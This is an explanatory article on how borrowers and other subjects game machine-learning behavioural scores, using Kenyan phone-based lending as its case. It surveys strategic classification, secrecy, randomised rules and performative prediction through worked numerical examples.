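# How people game AI systems that score their behaviour, and what it does to accuracy and fairness

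## What behavioural scoring is and what counts as gaming it

Behavioural scoring uses records of what people do, such as the calls they make, the payments they send and how they run an account, to predict something about them that an organisation cannot observe directly. Lenders use it to predict who will repay, payment companies to pick out transactions that look fraudulent, and employers to shortlist applicants. In most current systems, a machine-learning model turns the records into a number, which the organisation acts on. The people scored are the subjects, the organisation is the decision-maker, and each recorded action the model uses is a behavioural signal.

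People can change their behaviour in response to being scored. A person who learns that frequent deposits raise her credit score can make more deposits. If she is no more likely to repay afterwards, she has gamed the score by changing a signal to get a better decision without changing the quality that the score should predict. If enough people do the same, deposits stop being a useful guide to repayment.

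Small loans over mobile phones are a useful example because a phone is often the only formal record a borrower has. Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, note that two billion people lack bank accounts, but most poor consumers leave a detailed trail of phone use. Kenya went furthest in using phone records for lending. In 2012, Safaricom, the country's dominant phone company, and a commercial bank started M-Shwari, which makes loans entirely over the phone. Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, a nine-month ethnography of credit scoring in Nairobi, cite a World Bank figure that 32% of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers, and default rates on digital loans as high as 40%.

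### One loan application, from phone records to repayment

Suppose a trader in Nairobi installs a lending app and asks for 500 Kenyan shillings, about four US dollars. The app requests permission to read her text messages. Banks and M-Pesa, Safaricom's mobile-money service, send an alert after every transaction, so software that reads the alerts can rebuild much of her financial statement. People first have to label messages to train the software. Mwesigwa and colleagues describe a contractor whose team labelled 50,000 messages for a Silicon Valley startup and suggested extra categories from local experience, such as sports betting and food.

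The software then condenses the messages into features, which are numbers such as last month's income or the spread of her spending. Other lenders start from call records. Björkegren and Grissen, working with a South American phone company, computed about 5,500 indicators for 7,068 subscribers without using the content of any call. The indicators measured how erratic a person's phone use was, whether it was growing, whether it followed a monthly rhythm (which may point to a salary) and whether other people returned their calls. Lenders often use far fewer features in practice. Practitioners in Nairobi usually aimed for under 20, and one dismissed boasts of thousands as a "PR exercise".

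Next a model combines the features into a score. At one large Kenyan bank the model is a logistic regression, which computes the probability of default as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The x's are the applicant's features. The weights w and the constant b are the values that best fit the outcomes of past borrowers. A lender with no past borrowers has to make up the weights, which a consultant who had built such scorecards called "expert guesswork". The lender sets the w's but the trader can change some of the x's, so gaming the score means changing an x that has a large weight.

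The lender approves applicants whose predicted risk falls below a threshold. M-Shwari has such a cutoff, and *The Impact of Digital Credit on Kenyan Households' Resilience to Financial Shocks*, from Innovations for Poverty Action, compares households just above and below it. People near the cutoff have the most to gain from a small change in a signal. Some lenders have made the threshold less strict. For example, a startup that Mwesigwa and colleagues call Moonshot gives each borrower a credit limit instead of a yes or no, and raises the limit as their behaviour improves.

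Some weeks later, the loan is labelled as repaid or defaulted. The cutoff for default is a convention. The South American company counted subscribers as in default once a bill was more than 15 days overdue, and 11% of subscribers defaulted by that definition. The label reveals one kind of mistake, the false approval, in which the lender accepts someone who then defaults. The opposite mistake is the false refusal, in which the lender turns away someone who would have repaid.

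Both mistakes remain common even with a useful score. Björkegren and Grissen found that if a company approved the safer half of subscribers with credit histories, 8.3% of those approved would default if it ranked applicants by phone records, against 9.7% if it ranked them by credit bureau scores. If 11% of all these subscribers would default, then out of every 100 applicants the phone-based rule approves about 4 who default and refuses about 43 who would have repaid. Most of those 43 are refused because the company approves only half of applicants, and even a perfect score would refuse 39 good borrowers.

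A lender's records show its false approvals but mostly miss its false refusals, because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Approval doesn't guarantee a repayment record either, since some people who are approved never borrow. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019) found that only 34% of people eligible for an M-Shwari loan took one. The South American company had lent permissively in order to learn, which let Björkegren and Grissen test different rules on the same people. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Among subscribers with bureau files, phone-based models reached only 0.61 to 0.76 and bureau models 0.51 to 0.57, even before anyone had a reason to game the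 scores.

Behavioural scoring assumes that next year's applicants will resemble last year's. When they don't, statisticians call the change distribution shift and practitioners call it drift. As prices rise, betting apps spread and phone companies change their tariffs, the model's old weights fit less well. Lenders respond by retraining, which means refitting the model on data gathered while an earlier version was in use. One large Kenyan bank updates its models for existing customers every month, while Moonshot, which has at least 15 models, does so less regularly. Gaming is a distribution shift caused by the use of the score itself. The lender then retrains on people who have already adjusted to the last version, and it has labels only for the applicants that version approved.

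### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists ran into the same difficulty in the 1970s. Goodhart's law states that a statistical regularity breaks down once a government relies on it for control. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, put it in a footnote to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia's bibliography lists that paper as the first reference to the law. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) calls the footnote "jocular" and recalls that an equation he had estimated for Britain's demand for money failed within a couple of years. He adds that in most developed countries, the monetary measure that performed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its indicator. The familiar version of the law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later rewording.

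According to the Lucas critique, people choose their behaviour to suit the policy they face, so a model fitted under one policy will mispredict what they do under another. The American economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) against models which implied that governments could lower unemployment by accepting lasting inflation. The argument also applies to lending. A link between deposits and repayment measured before deposits helped anyone get a loan is a poor guide to the link afterwards. Lucas thought an observer had some hope of estimating how people would respond to a rule if they knew and understood it.

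Neither idea specifies how much accuracy a score will lose or how quickly. Goodhart wrote that the regularity will "collapse", but a score could lose a tenth of its accuracy or nearly all of it, and this could take a week or a decade.

### Gaming, improvement, error correction and fraud

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), an early formal treatment of classifiers whose subjects respond to them, uses an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school. If schools admitted children on that basis, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. They would not be lying or breaking any rule, which is part of the paper's definition of gaming.

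Other responses to a score deserve other names. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reserve "gaming" for behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. They set it apart from behaviour that makes people more eligible, and from behaviour that corrects an algorithm's mistake. Examples from credit, with fraud added, would be:

- Gaming: a customer passes the same few thousand shillings in and out of her account because she has heard that activity raises her limit. A data scientist at a Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that limits tied to transactions were open to this kind of manipulation.
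- Improvement: she pays off a loan from another lender, which leaves more of her income free for the next repayment.
- Error correction: she has bought a phone number that the phone company resold after a spell of disuse, and she gets the previous holder's unpaid loans off her record. An engineer from a large phone company raised the case of numbers with six or seven past identities behind them.
- Fraud: she applies in someone else's name.

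These categories can overlap. For example, the same change in behaviour can be partly gaming and partly improvement. Suppose a shopkeeper starts running all her takings through one account to raise her credit limit, and her predicted risk of default falls from 15% to 10%. Keeping the money in one place may also help her plan, so that her true risk falls from 15% to 14%. One of the five percentage points is then improvement and the other four are gaming. Her motive doesn't help to separate them, since she wanted the higher limit either way.

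Whether padding a signal counts as gaming is less clear when the applicant would have repaid all along. Some of the 43 good borrowers whom the lender refused in the calculation above could get a loan by padding their account activity. On the plain definition they are gaming, because they change a signal without changing their creditworthiness. Cofone and Strandburg would disagree, since these applicants are escaping an unjustified refusal and the result is a better decision. The disagreement affects how researchers measure harm. Counting every inflated signal as harm overstates the damage, while looking only at defaults misses the effort good borrowers put into getting a loan they should have had anyway.

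The same act can also count as gaming or not depending on who does it. Some Kenyan borrowers change SIM cards to escape their debts, but someone with a resold number might do it to escape debts that belong to another person. Lenders have trouble telling such cases apart. A Moonshot developer described a case he or she called "weird", in which one device was used for 20 loan applications in ten days, with four phone numbers. This may well be fraud, but a phone shared by a family or a shop could produce a similar record. Mwesigwa and colleagues found that as lenders designed their systems around the cheating they expected, they came to treat ordinary practices as suspicious.

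### What gaming requires

Gaming requires an imperfect proxy, a signal that stands in for the quality of interest but isn't tightly bound to it. Cofone and Strandburg point out that faithful proxies are hard to game because they usually have a causal connection to that quality. A record of past repayment is nearly a faithful proxy because, apart from fraud, the main way to build one is to repay. Account activity is a much looser proxy. A loose proxy can still be hard to game if it rests on something people cannot change, such as their age.

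The subject also needs to know something about the rule, though not the formula. Details leak, and Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often learn about a classifier by watching whom it accepts. Many lenders keep their rules secret for this reason, though secrecy has its own drawbacks. Complexity also helps the lender, because an applicant can hardly work out which combination of thousands of indicators to change. But Björkegren and Grissen chose indicators with an intuitive link to repayment, because these tend to be more stable over time and easier to explain to lenders. Applicants presumably also guess these indicators first.

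Then there must be an affordable way to shift the signal, and a reward worth the expense. The manipulation cost is what a subject pays, in money, time or effort, to move a signal by a given amount. If a loan is worth B to her, the shift raises her chance of approval by Δq and the manipulation cost is c, gaming pays when

B × Δq > c.

In game theory, a subject makes a best response when she picks the behaviour that leaves her best off after accounting for effort and expense. For a single loan of 500 shillings, the benefit B is small, so hardly any effort is worthwhile. B grows if good behaviour on small loans leads to a limit of 20,000 shillings, and lenders in Nairobi worried about borrowers working their way up to larger loans like this.

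Defences reduce the same terms. The Kenyan bank whose limits were open to manipulation now takes 85% of its final score from credit bureau data and 15% from its own internal score, which lowers Δq by limiting how far account activity can move the total. It also checks what the customer can afford and lends less than that, which caps B. But honest activity also counts for less, and customers with thin bureau files have little besides that activity to show that they can repay.

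### Speed, accuracy and harm

Even where the conditions for gaming exist, three questions remain open: how quickly people learn to game a score, how much accuracy the decision-maker loses, and who bears the harm. People who game the score spend time and money on activity that produces nothing. Honest applicants may drop below the threshold because others have inflated their signals. The lender absorbs the losses from extra defaults or passes them on in higher prices, and customers who did nothing unusual can come under suspicion.

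| Evidence | Speed | Accuracy | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical models | Rounds of response and retraining, with no calendar attached | Loss under assumed costs and knowledge | Which groups lose if their manipulation costs are higher |
| Controlled experiments | Response within the days or weeks of the study | Error with and without gaming, under rules that researchers set | Differences between participants, at the study's stakes |
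| Credit records and production data | Real dates, where the researcher knows when the rule changed | Real defaults and fraud losses, mixed with other causes of drift | Outcomes for people whom the system accepted, few for those it refused |
| Insider reports | Impressions | Seldom a figure | Tactics, defences and side effects, without counts |

Experiments are better for studying accuracy because researchers can change the scoring rule while keeping other conditions roughly constant, as one team did with working phones in Kenya. Records from real lenders cover more people and more money, but accuracy can drop after launch for reasons other than gaming. Moonshot's first model relied on total cash flow over six months, on the theory that people who handled a lot of money would repay a small loan. Only about 20% of the loans were repaid. According to the developer, borrowers with large cash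 flows did not much mind the small penalties and repaid when they felt like it. Cash flow was a poor predictor of repayment from the start, but a researcher who saw only the default rates could easily have blamed manipulation.

Insiders can rule out some of these confusions because they know what the model used and when it changed, but their accounts contain few numbers. The bank data scientist described a weakness and its fix but did not say how many customers had exploited the weakness, how long they took to find it, or how much it cost the bank.

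## Models of a scorer facing people who respond

Mathematical models of gaming treat scoring as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and the subjects respond. This field is called strategic classification, after the paper by Hardt and colleagues, but the problem is older. *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Nilesh Dalvi and co-authors, came out of the fight against spam. Hardt and colleagues describe this early work as built on zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. That suits spam better than lending or admissions, since a college and a good student both gain when she gets in. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), by Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer, is closer to strategic classification because it uses a game in which one player commits to a move and the other reacts. It concentrates on linear classifiers and on cost functions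 that grow with the square of the distance moved.

### The order of play

In the game of Hardt and colleagues, each subject starts with features x and a true label h(x), which is +1 if she is qualified and −1 if she isn't.

1. The decision-maker publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (refuse) for every possible set of features.
2. Each subject sees f and may change her features from x to some y, at a manipulation cost c(x, y).
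3. The decision-maker applies f to the new features. The decision is correct if it matches h(x), the label that belonged to the original ones.

Because the label stays fixed, every change of features in this game is gaming and none is improvement. The subject's best response is

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y).

Going from refusal to acceptance raises f from −1 to +1, so the subject gains 2. A subject whom f already accepts has nothing to gain by changing her features, so she keeps them. A subject whom f refuses finds the lowest-cost change that would get her accepted, and makes it if the cost is below 2.

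The decision-maker wants the f that maximises the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x). Hardt and colleagues call the highest achievable probability the strategic maximum, and they call a rule trained to come close to it strategy-robust. The decision-maker knows the cost function in both versions of the game. In the simpler version it also knows everyone's label, while in the more realistic one it has only a sample of labelled people, with their features recorded before any gaming.

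### One threshold, worked through

Suppose people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those at 6 or above are qualified. Approval is worth 1 (instead of 2, to keep the numbers simple), and each point a person adds to their score takes 0.5 away from that benefit, so people will raise their scores by up to two points if that gets them approved.

With a threshold of 6, the lender approves everyone from 4 upwards. The people between 4 and 6 are unqualified, so 20% of its decisions are wrong. If it raises the threshold to 8, every decision is correct, because only people above 6 can profitably reach 8. But qualified people between 6 and 8 then have to raise their scores to get an approval they should have had without doing so.

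| Threshold | Approved after responding | Wrong decisions | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, nobody responds | 6 and above | 0% | Nobody |
| 6 | 4 and above | 20%, all false approvals | People from 4 to 6, all unqualified |
| 7 | 5 and above | 10%, all false approvals | People from 5 to 7, half of them qualified |
| 8 | 6 and above | 0% | People from 6 to 8, all qualified |
| 9 | 7 and above | 10%, all false refusals | People from 7 to 9, all qualified |

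In every row where people respond, a fifth of them spend an average of 0.5 each. So raising the threshold, at least in this example, shifts the spending from unqualified people to qualified ones without reducing the total waste. The average amount that qualified people spend to get accepted is known as the social burden.

The threshold of 8 is also hard to keep. Once people have responded to it, the lender's records contain many people at exactly 8, all of whom repay, and nobody between 6 and 8. Any threshold in that gap fits the records perfectly. A lender that refitted its model and chose 7 would start making false approvals again.

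### When the best rule is easy to find

Real applicants have many features, and the lender has to decide which combinations to accept. How hard this is depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for what they call separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which assigns a number to each set of features. A subject's cost of changing her features is the number for the new set minus the number for the old one, or zero if the new number is the same or lower. For example, parents with 50 books who want to look like parents with 100 have to pay for 50 more.

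This makes the lender's problem much smaller. A refused applicant cares only about the accepted profile that is easiest to reach, so two rules that share that profile let in the same people. The lender therefore loses nothing by considering only rules of the form "accept anyone whose features are worth at least s", and only has to choose s. The algorithm takes candidate values of s from the sample, counts the mistakes each would produce once everyone who could reach it had done so, and keeps the best. Hardt and colleagues prove that with enough examples, the algorithm's accuracy comes within any chosen margin of the strategic maximum with high probability. Its running time stays manageable even if the pattern that separates qualified from unqualified people is computationally hard to learn, because gaming smooths out the pattern's fine detail.

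Unlike ordinary credit scoring, the resulting rule weights features by how hard they are to change. If each unit of change in a feature takes a fixed amount of effort or money, the best weights are proportional to those amounts, and the features' power to predict repayment affects only where the threshold goes. A feature that people can change without effort or money gets no weight, however well it predicted repayment before. The theorem guarantees the best accuracy available against people who respond, but that accuracy could still be poor if the features that are hardest to change have little to do with repayment.

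Not all costs are separable. A market trader may find it easy to imitate a shopkeeper's phone records and hard to imitate a civil servant's, while a teacher may find the reverse, so no single set of costs fits both. Hardt and colleagues show that any cost function on a finite population can be written as the minimum of several separable ones, and they extend their algorithm to this case. But the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of separable functions, which can be very large.

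They also prove that the problem is NP-hard for general costs, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a classification problem in which every move costs either 1.5 or 2.5. Acceptance is worth 2, so only the moves that cost 1.5 are worthwhile. Accepting one profile also lets in everyone who can reach it, so the right decision about each profile depends on the decisions about the others, much as the truth values in the puzzle depend on one another. The problem is NP-hard even if the lender knows every person's true label. However, this is a worst-case result, and it applies when the permitted gap from the optimum shrinks as the population grows. It doesn't rule out an efficient method for a lender satisfied with coming within, say, two percentage points of the optimum.

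Hardt and colleagues tested the separable-cost algorithm on 7,076 tips from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviewing local places. Half of the tips were labelled as spam. They used 15 of the 60 available features and gave each a rough cost. Removing a web address or phone number got a coefficient of 1, since a spam message earns less without them, and adding words got 0.1. They compared the algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming. To make the test harder, they gave their algorithm the wrong costs. The true costs had different weights and an extra term that grew with the square of the distance moved. Their algorithm was still more accurate than the standard classifier after only a small amount of gaming, and a hybrid of the two often struck a better balance.

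The researchers calculated how each message would change if its author made a best response, rather than observing spammers rewrite their messages. The result is good evidence that the algorithm tolerates mistakes about costs, but it doesn't test whether spammers respond as the model assumes.

### When people differ in their ability to game

The lender in the threshold example can undo the gaming because everyone raises their score by the same two points. Suppose instead that only half of the people at each score can do this, and the lender can't tell which half. With a threshold of 6, the lender wrongly accepts gamers whose true scores are between 4 and 6, or 10% of the population. A threshold of 8 keeps them out but wrongly refuses non-gamers between 6 and 8, who are another 10%. A threshold of 7 halves each kind of error, so the total is still 10%, and no other threshold does better. To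 avoid both errors, the lender would need a threshold of 8 for gamers and 6 for everyone else, but a recorded score of 7 could be a true 7 or a 5 raised by two points.

The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this loss of information in a model where the decision is an amount, such as a credit limit or an interest rate. Each subject has a natural action η, which is the signal she would produce without gaming, and a gaming ability γ. The decision-maker sets y = βx + β₀, where x is the signal it sees and β is the weight it puts on that signal. The subject responds with

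x = η + mβγ,

where m measures how manipulable the signal is for everybody. A heavier weight thus produces more gaming. The decision-maker wants y to match η, and its loss is the average squared gap between them. If γ is the same for everyone, it can subtract mβγ from each signal and recover η exactly. If γ varies, a high x can come from a high η or a high γ, and the signal alone can't separate them.

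Suppose m = 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated with equal variance. With the best choice of β₀, the formula for the loss reduces to (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the loss from reacting too little to real differences between people, and the second is the loss from noise that gaming adds. Frankel and Kartik compare three weights for this case, and the formula gives the loss for each.

| How the decision-maker picks the weight | Weight β | Loss |
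| --- | --- | --- |
| Fits it to data from before anyone gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits it until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the weight with the lowest loss | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Ignoring the signal and treating everyone as average also gives a loss of 1.00, so in this case a decision-maker who fails to anticipate gaming does no better than one with no data. Refitting recovers about two thirds of what was lost. Committing to a lower weight recovers only a little more, though Frankel and Kartik show that it can recover much more when the best gamers tend to have the lowest natural actions. No linear rule can avoid the remaining loss of 0.29.

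The best weight lies below the refitted one. At 0.68 the decision-maker is making the best use of the data it receives, and a slightly lower weight uses that data almost as well while reducing gaming, which makes everyone's signal more informative. The lower weight is hard to stick to, because once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, their data are clean enough that the best-fitting weight is 0.74, and the decision-maker will want to raise it. Competition adds to the temptation, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to banks that don't.

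*Muddled Information* (2019), by the same two economists, shows that as the reward for a high signal rises, the signal reveals more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions. Showing the signal to more observers can therefore leave the existing ones worse informed. If landlords and employers begin to check credit scores, for example, people have more reason to inflate them, and the scores may become less useful to lenders.

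Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extends the analysis to several features and separates the company that computes the score from the lender that uses it. The most accurate linear score underweights some features to discourage gaming and overweights others to stay correct on average. Under some simplifying assumptions, it underweights a feature more when people differ more in their ability to game it. Less intuitively, it also underweights a feature more when the feature is more informative about quality, presumably because such a feature would otherwise carry a large weight and attract the most gaming. Separating the scorer from the lender helps with the commitment problem, because a lender that sees only the final score can't work out the separate features and so can't undo the underweighting. Ball suggests that FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, roughly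 fits the model. Some information is still permanently lost. If the lender sees the features directly and gaming ability varies separately on each one, Ball proves that no equilibrium, linear or otherwise, reveals everything.

Using signals that are harder to game can increase gaming if some opportunity to game remains. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, examines scores that set a price, such as the terms of a loan. If gaming accounts for most of the variation in the score, removing some of the opportunity to game makes lenders trust the score more. The reward for gaming then rises faster than the opportunity shrinks, so people game more. This can't happen where the score only ranks people for a fixed number of places.

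### Secrecy and its price

The models so far assume that subjects know the rule, but a lender could keep it secret. In the threshold example, perfect secrecy gives the best result, because with a secret threshold of 6 and nobody responding, every decision is correct and nobody puts effort into changing their score. Hardt and colleagues aimed for published rules that would perform about as well as secret ones.

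Secrecy is seldom perfect. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German campaign that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of SCHUFA, a credit bureau. A cautious lender might therefore use a strategy-robust rule and also keep it secret. Subjects then respond to their guess at the rule. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the lender's error rate when subjects respond to this guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule.

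A secret threshold can cause many wrong decisions even when people guess it closely. Suppose the lender sets the threshold at 8 and everyone believes it is 7.9. Only 1% of people, those between 7.9 and 8, would be classified differently under the two thresholds. But qualified people between 6 and 7.9 now raise their scores only to 7.9, and those between 7.9 and 8 don't move because they think they are safe. The lender refuses them all, and its error rate goes from zero to 20%. Guessing too high does less damage. If everyone believes the threshold is 8.5, only people between 6 and 6.5 give up, which makes 5% of decisions wrong, while those between 8 and 8.5 raise their scores unnecessarily. The first case is extreme, because everyone makes the same mistake and nobody leaves a safety margin. Real applicants' guesses would probably vary more, and they would probably be more cautious.

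Ghalme and colleagues prove a general version of this. Some people's outcomes depend on whether they respond to the real rule or to the guess. The paper shows that the lender would accept all of these people under a published rule and refuses all of them under the secret one. If their share of the population is more than twice the published rule's error rate, the price of opacity must be positive. Otherwise it can be negative, because a wrong guess sometimes stops unqualified people from gaming the rule successfully.

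The same team then tested how hiding the rule affects accuracy, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site. They trained the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues on six features, including available credit and the number of credit inquiries. When simulated applicants knew the rule, the algorithm's error rate was close to the 16% of an ordinary classifier facing people who didn't game. When each applicant had to infer the rule from the outcomes of a few other people, the error rate rose by about 9 percentage points. It was still about 4 points higher when each applicant could study 4,096 other cases, far more than any real borrower would see.

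The harm fell mostly on people with little information. When applicants had only a few examples to learn from, the lender refused roughly half of the low-risk applicants it would have approved under a published rule. In one simulated case, a real member of Prosper's social network originally had features good enough for a loan. The lender had refused all but one of her connections, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was refused. The labels were Prosper's own risk ratings, so they don't show who repaid, and the applicants' responses were again calculated.

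The price of opacity also compares only two of the lender's options, publishing a strategy-robust rule and keeping it secret. A lender might instead keep an ordinary rule secret and find that hardly anyone games it, perhaps because it depends on thousands of phone indicators. The Prosper results are a good argument against raising the threshold and hiding it at the same time, but a much weaker one against secrecy in general.

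Cofone and Strandburg ask, from a legal perspective, whether to believe decision-makers who say they need secrecy. They draw on the principal-agent problem from economics, in which someone acting on another's behalf has interests of their own. They argue that organisations that make consequential decisions about people are, to varying degrees, agents of the public. Such an organisation may keep its rule secret to prevent gaming, but secrecy also hides bias, careless design and the use of cheap but inaccurate signals. Because outsiders can't tell whether the organisation wants to prevent gaming or hide these faults, Cofone and Strandburg would not leave it to the organisation to decide whether the rule stays secret.

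They propose that the organisation first disclose its error profile, which is no help to someone who wants to game the score. The profile shows how often the organisation makes each kind of mistake and how the mistakes fall across groups. Large disparities between groups, or a strong tilt towards one kind of mistake, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could try to rebut. Disclosure could also vary with the audience, so that a regulator might see details that applicants don't. They accept that gaming wastes effort and makes decisions less informative, but think these harms justify much less secrecy than organisations claim.

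The error profile is the weak point, at least for lending, because lenders mostly can't tell which of the applicants they refused would have repaid. A lender that wrongly refuses many members of one group might therefore report a clean profile in good faith, unless a regulator made it lend to some of the people it would normally turn away.

### Randomised rules

A lender can also discourage gaming by making its decisions partly random. In the threshold example, suppose the chance of approval is zero up to a score of 5, rises steadily to one at a score of 7, and stays there. An extra point costs 0.5 and raises the chance of approval by at most a half, which is worth 0.5, so nobody gains by moving. The lender gets 5% of decisions wrong, all for people scoring between 5 and 7, and nobody incurs a gaming cost. If half of the people can't game, the lender still gets 5% wrong, while the best threshold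 gets 10% wrong. Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg argued for this kind of rule in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020). A drawback is that two people with the same score can get different decisions, which would be hard to justify to the one who was rejected.

Randomness doesn't help in every model. Ball finds that random linear scores do no better than fixed ones in his, perhaps because the decision there is already an amount that varies smoothly with the score.

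The lottery above works because the lender already knows who is qualified at each score. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a lender that has to learn this as it goes. T applicants arrive one at a time. For each applicant, the lender draws a rule at random, with probabilities it can adjust as it learns. It then sees her features after any gaming, and whether she was qualified. The lender also knows which profiles each applicant could reach. Its regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single rule out of n candidates.

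Saba Ahmadi and colleagues showed in 2023 that the lender does better if applicants see the result of the draw before they respond. When the lender reveals the draw, each applicant responds to one particular rule. The expected number of mistakes is then an average over the separate rules, and the lender can learn by shifting probability towards those that do well. When the lender hides the draw, applicants respond to the whole mixture, and regret can keep growing in proportion to T, in which case the lender never catches up with the best rule.

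With revealed draws, Hutton and colleagues reduce regret to the order of √(T log n). The previous best guarantee grew roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new rate means about 100 avoidable mistakes over 10,000 applicants instead of 1,000. No method can achieve a better rate even when nobody games, so in this respect gaming need not slow learning.

One of their algorithms assumes that some candidate rule makes no mistakes. The lender usually draws a rule at random from the candidates it hasn't eliminated. Occasionally it announces that it will approve the next applicant whatever her features. She then has no reason to game, so the lender sees her true features and can eliminate every rule that would have misjudged her. These rounds eliminate many rules when many of the remaining ones are bad, and when few are bad, a random draw is seldom wrong. With 1,000 candidate rules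 and 10,000 applicants, the lender would approve about 2.6% of applicants unconditionally under the algorithm's formula.

The general model assumes that a lender learns whether every applicant was qualified, including those it refused, which is unrealistic. But this particular algorithm learns only from the rounds in which the lender approves the applicant regardless, and in those rounds a real lender would see who repaid, though it would also bear the defaults. Hutton and colleagues prove that, over a long enough run, randomised learners face the same kind of lower bound on mistakes as deterministic ones, and that this bound grows with the number of profiles each applicant can reach.

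### Untested assumptions about subjects

None of these papers contains observations of people responding to a score. The models of Frankel and Kartik, of Ball, and of Hutton and colleagues are theoretical, and in the spam and Prosper experiments a computer calculated the responses. Their assumptions about how people behave are therefore open to question.

These models usually assume that a subject knows the rule and her own costs, works out her best response and carries it out exactly. Ghalme and colleagues drop the assumption that she knows the rule, but in their main experiments each applicant still treats her guess about it as correct. They leave people who reason imperfectly, or who weigh up their uncertainty about the rule, largely to future work. The models also leave out habit, advice from friends and the time it takes to notice that a rule has changed.

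Another assumption is that gaming is equally difficult and equally rewarding for everyone. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) points out that many papers on strategic classification make this assumption implicitly, and instead gives each agent its own aversion to gaming. Ball's model and Frankel and Kartik's model also allow for differences between people, so they need to know how the ability to game relates to quality. Ball assumes the two are unrelated, while Frankel and Kartik think the relation could be positive or negative. Sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, whereas students with money for test preparation may also have had better schooling. How far a lender should reduce the weight on a signal depends partly on which of these is closer to the truth for borrowers.

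What the decision-maker knows about its subjects matters just as much. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues needs at least a rough cost function, and Hutton and colleagues need the full list of possible manipulations. They cite a 2023 result, by a group that included their co-author Han Shao, that a learner without this list may have to make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of candidate rules. With 1,000 candidates, this could mean hundreds of mistakes.

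Perhaps the most important assumption is that everyone who would gain from gaming does it. In the threshold example, let r be the share of people who respond. The ordinary threshold of 6 gets 20% × r of decisions wrong, and the strategy-robust threshold of 8 gets 20% × (1 − r) wrong, so the strategy-robust threshold is better only if more than half of the people respond. If one in ten do, it gets 18% of decisions wrong and the ordinary threshold gets 2% wrong. The spam experiment doesn't cover this case, because Hardt and colleagues varied how far the spammers would go but had all of them respond.

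## Models of repeated retraining and the speed of adaptation

In most of the models above, the decision-maker chooses a rule once and people respond once, but lenders and fraud teams retrain their models repeatedly. It isn't obvious whether this process leads to a stable model, how many rounds that takes, or how accurate the final model is.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces a version of this problem back almost a century, to work on economic forecasting. Publishing a forecast can change what people do, so the forecast comes true only if the forecaster has allowed for their reaction.

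### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues turned this idea into a general framework for machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. The framework covers gaming and also cases where the outcome itself changes, such as when a forecast of crime in one place leads police to add patrols that deter it.

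Let θ be a model's parameters, such as the weights and constant in a credit score, and let z be one person's features and label. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is a penalty that grows with the model's error on that person. The framework uses four definitions.

- The distribution map D links each model to the data it brings about. D(θ) is the distribution of features and labels that the decision-maker sees after deploying θ.
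- The performative risk PR(θ) is the average of ℓ(z; θ) over people drawn from D(θ), or in other words the model's loss once people have responded to it.
- A model θ is performatively stable if no other model fits D(θ) better. Retraining then gives back the same model.
- The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk.

A stable model is the best fit to existing data. The optimal model is chosen by also accounting for how the data would change under a different model. In Frankel and Kartik's example in the last section, the weight of 0.68 was stable, because refitting left it unchanged, while the weight of 0.59 was optimal.

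Perdomo and colleagues apply the framework to gaming by building D(θ) from each person's best response to θ, which replaces her original features, and her unchanged label. The performative optimum is then the best rule in the one-shot game.

### When retraining settles down

Whether retraining settles depends largely on how strongly people react to a change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues describe this with a sensitivity, ε. The distribution map is ε-sensitive if any two models θ and θ′ satisfy

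W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two sets of parameters. On the left, W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance people's records would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. If ε is small, similar models produce similar data.

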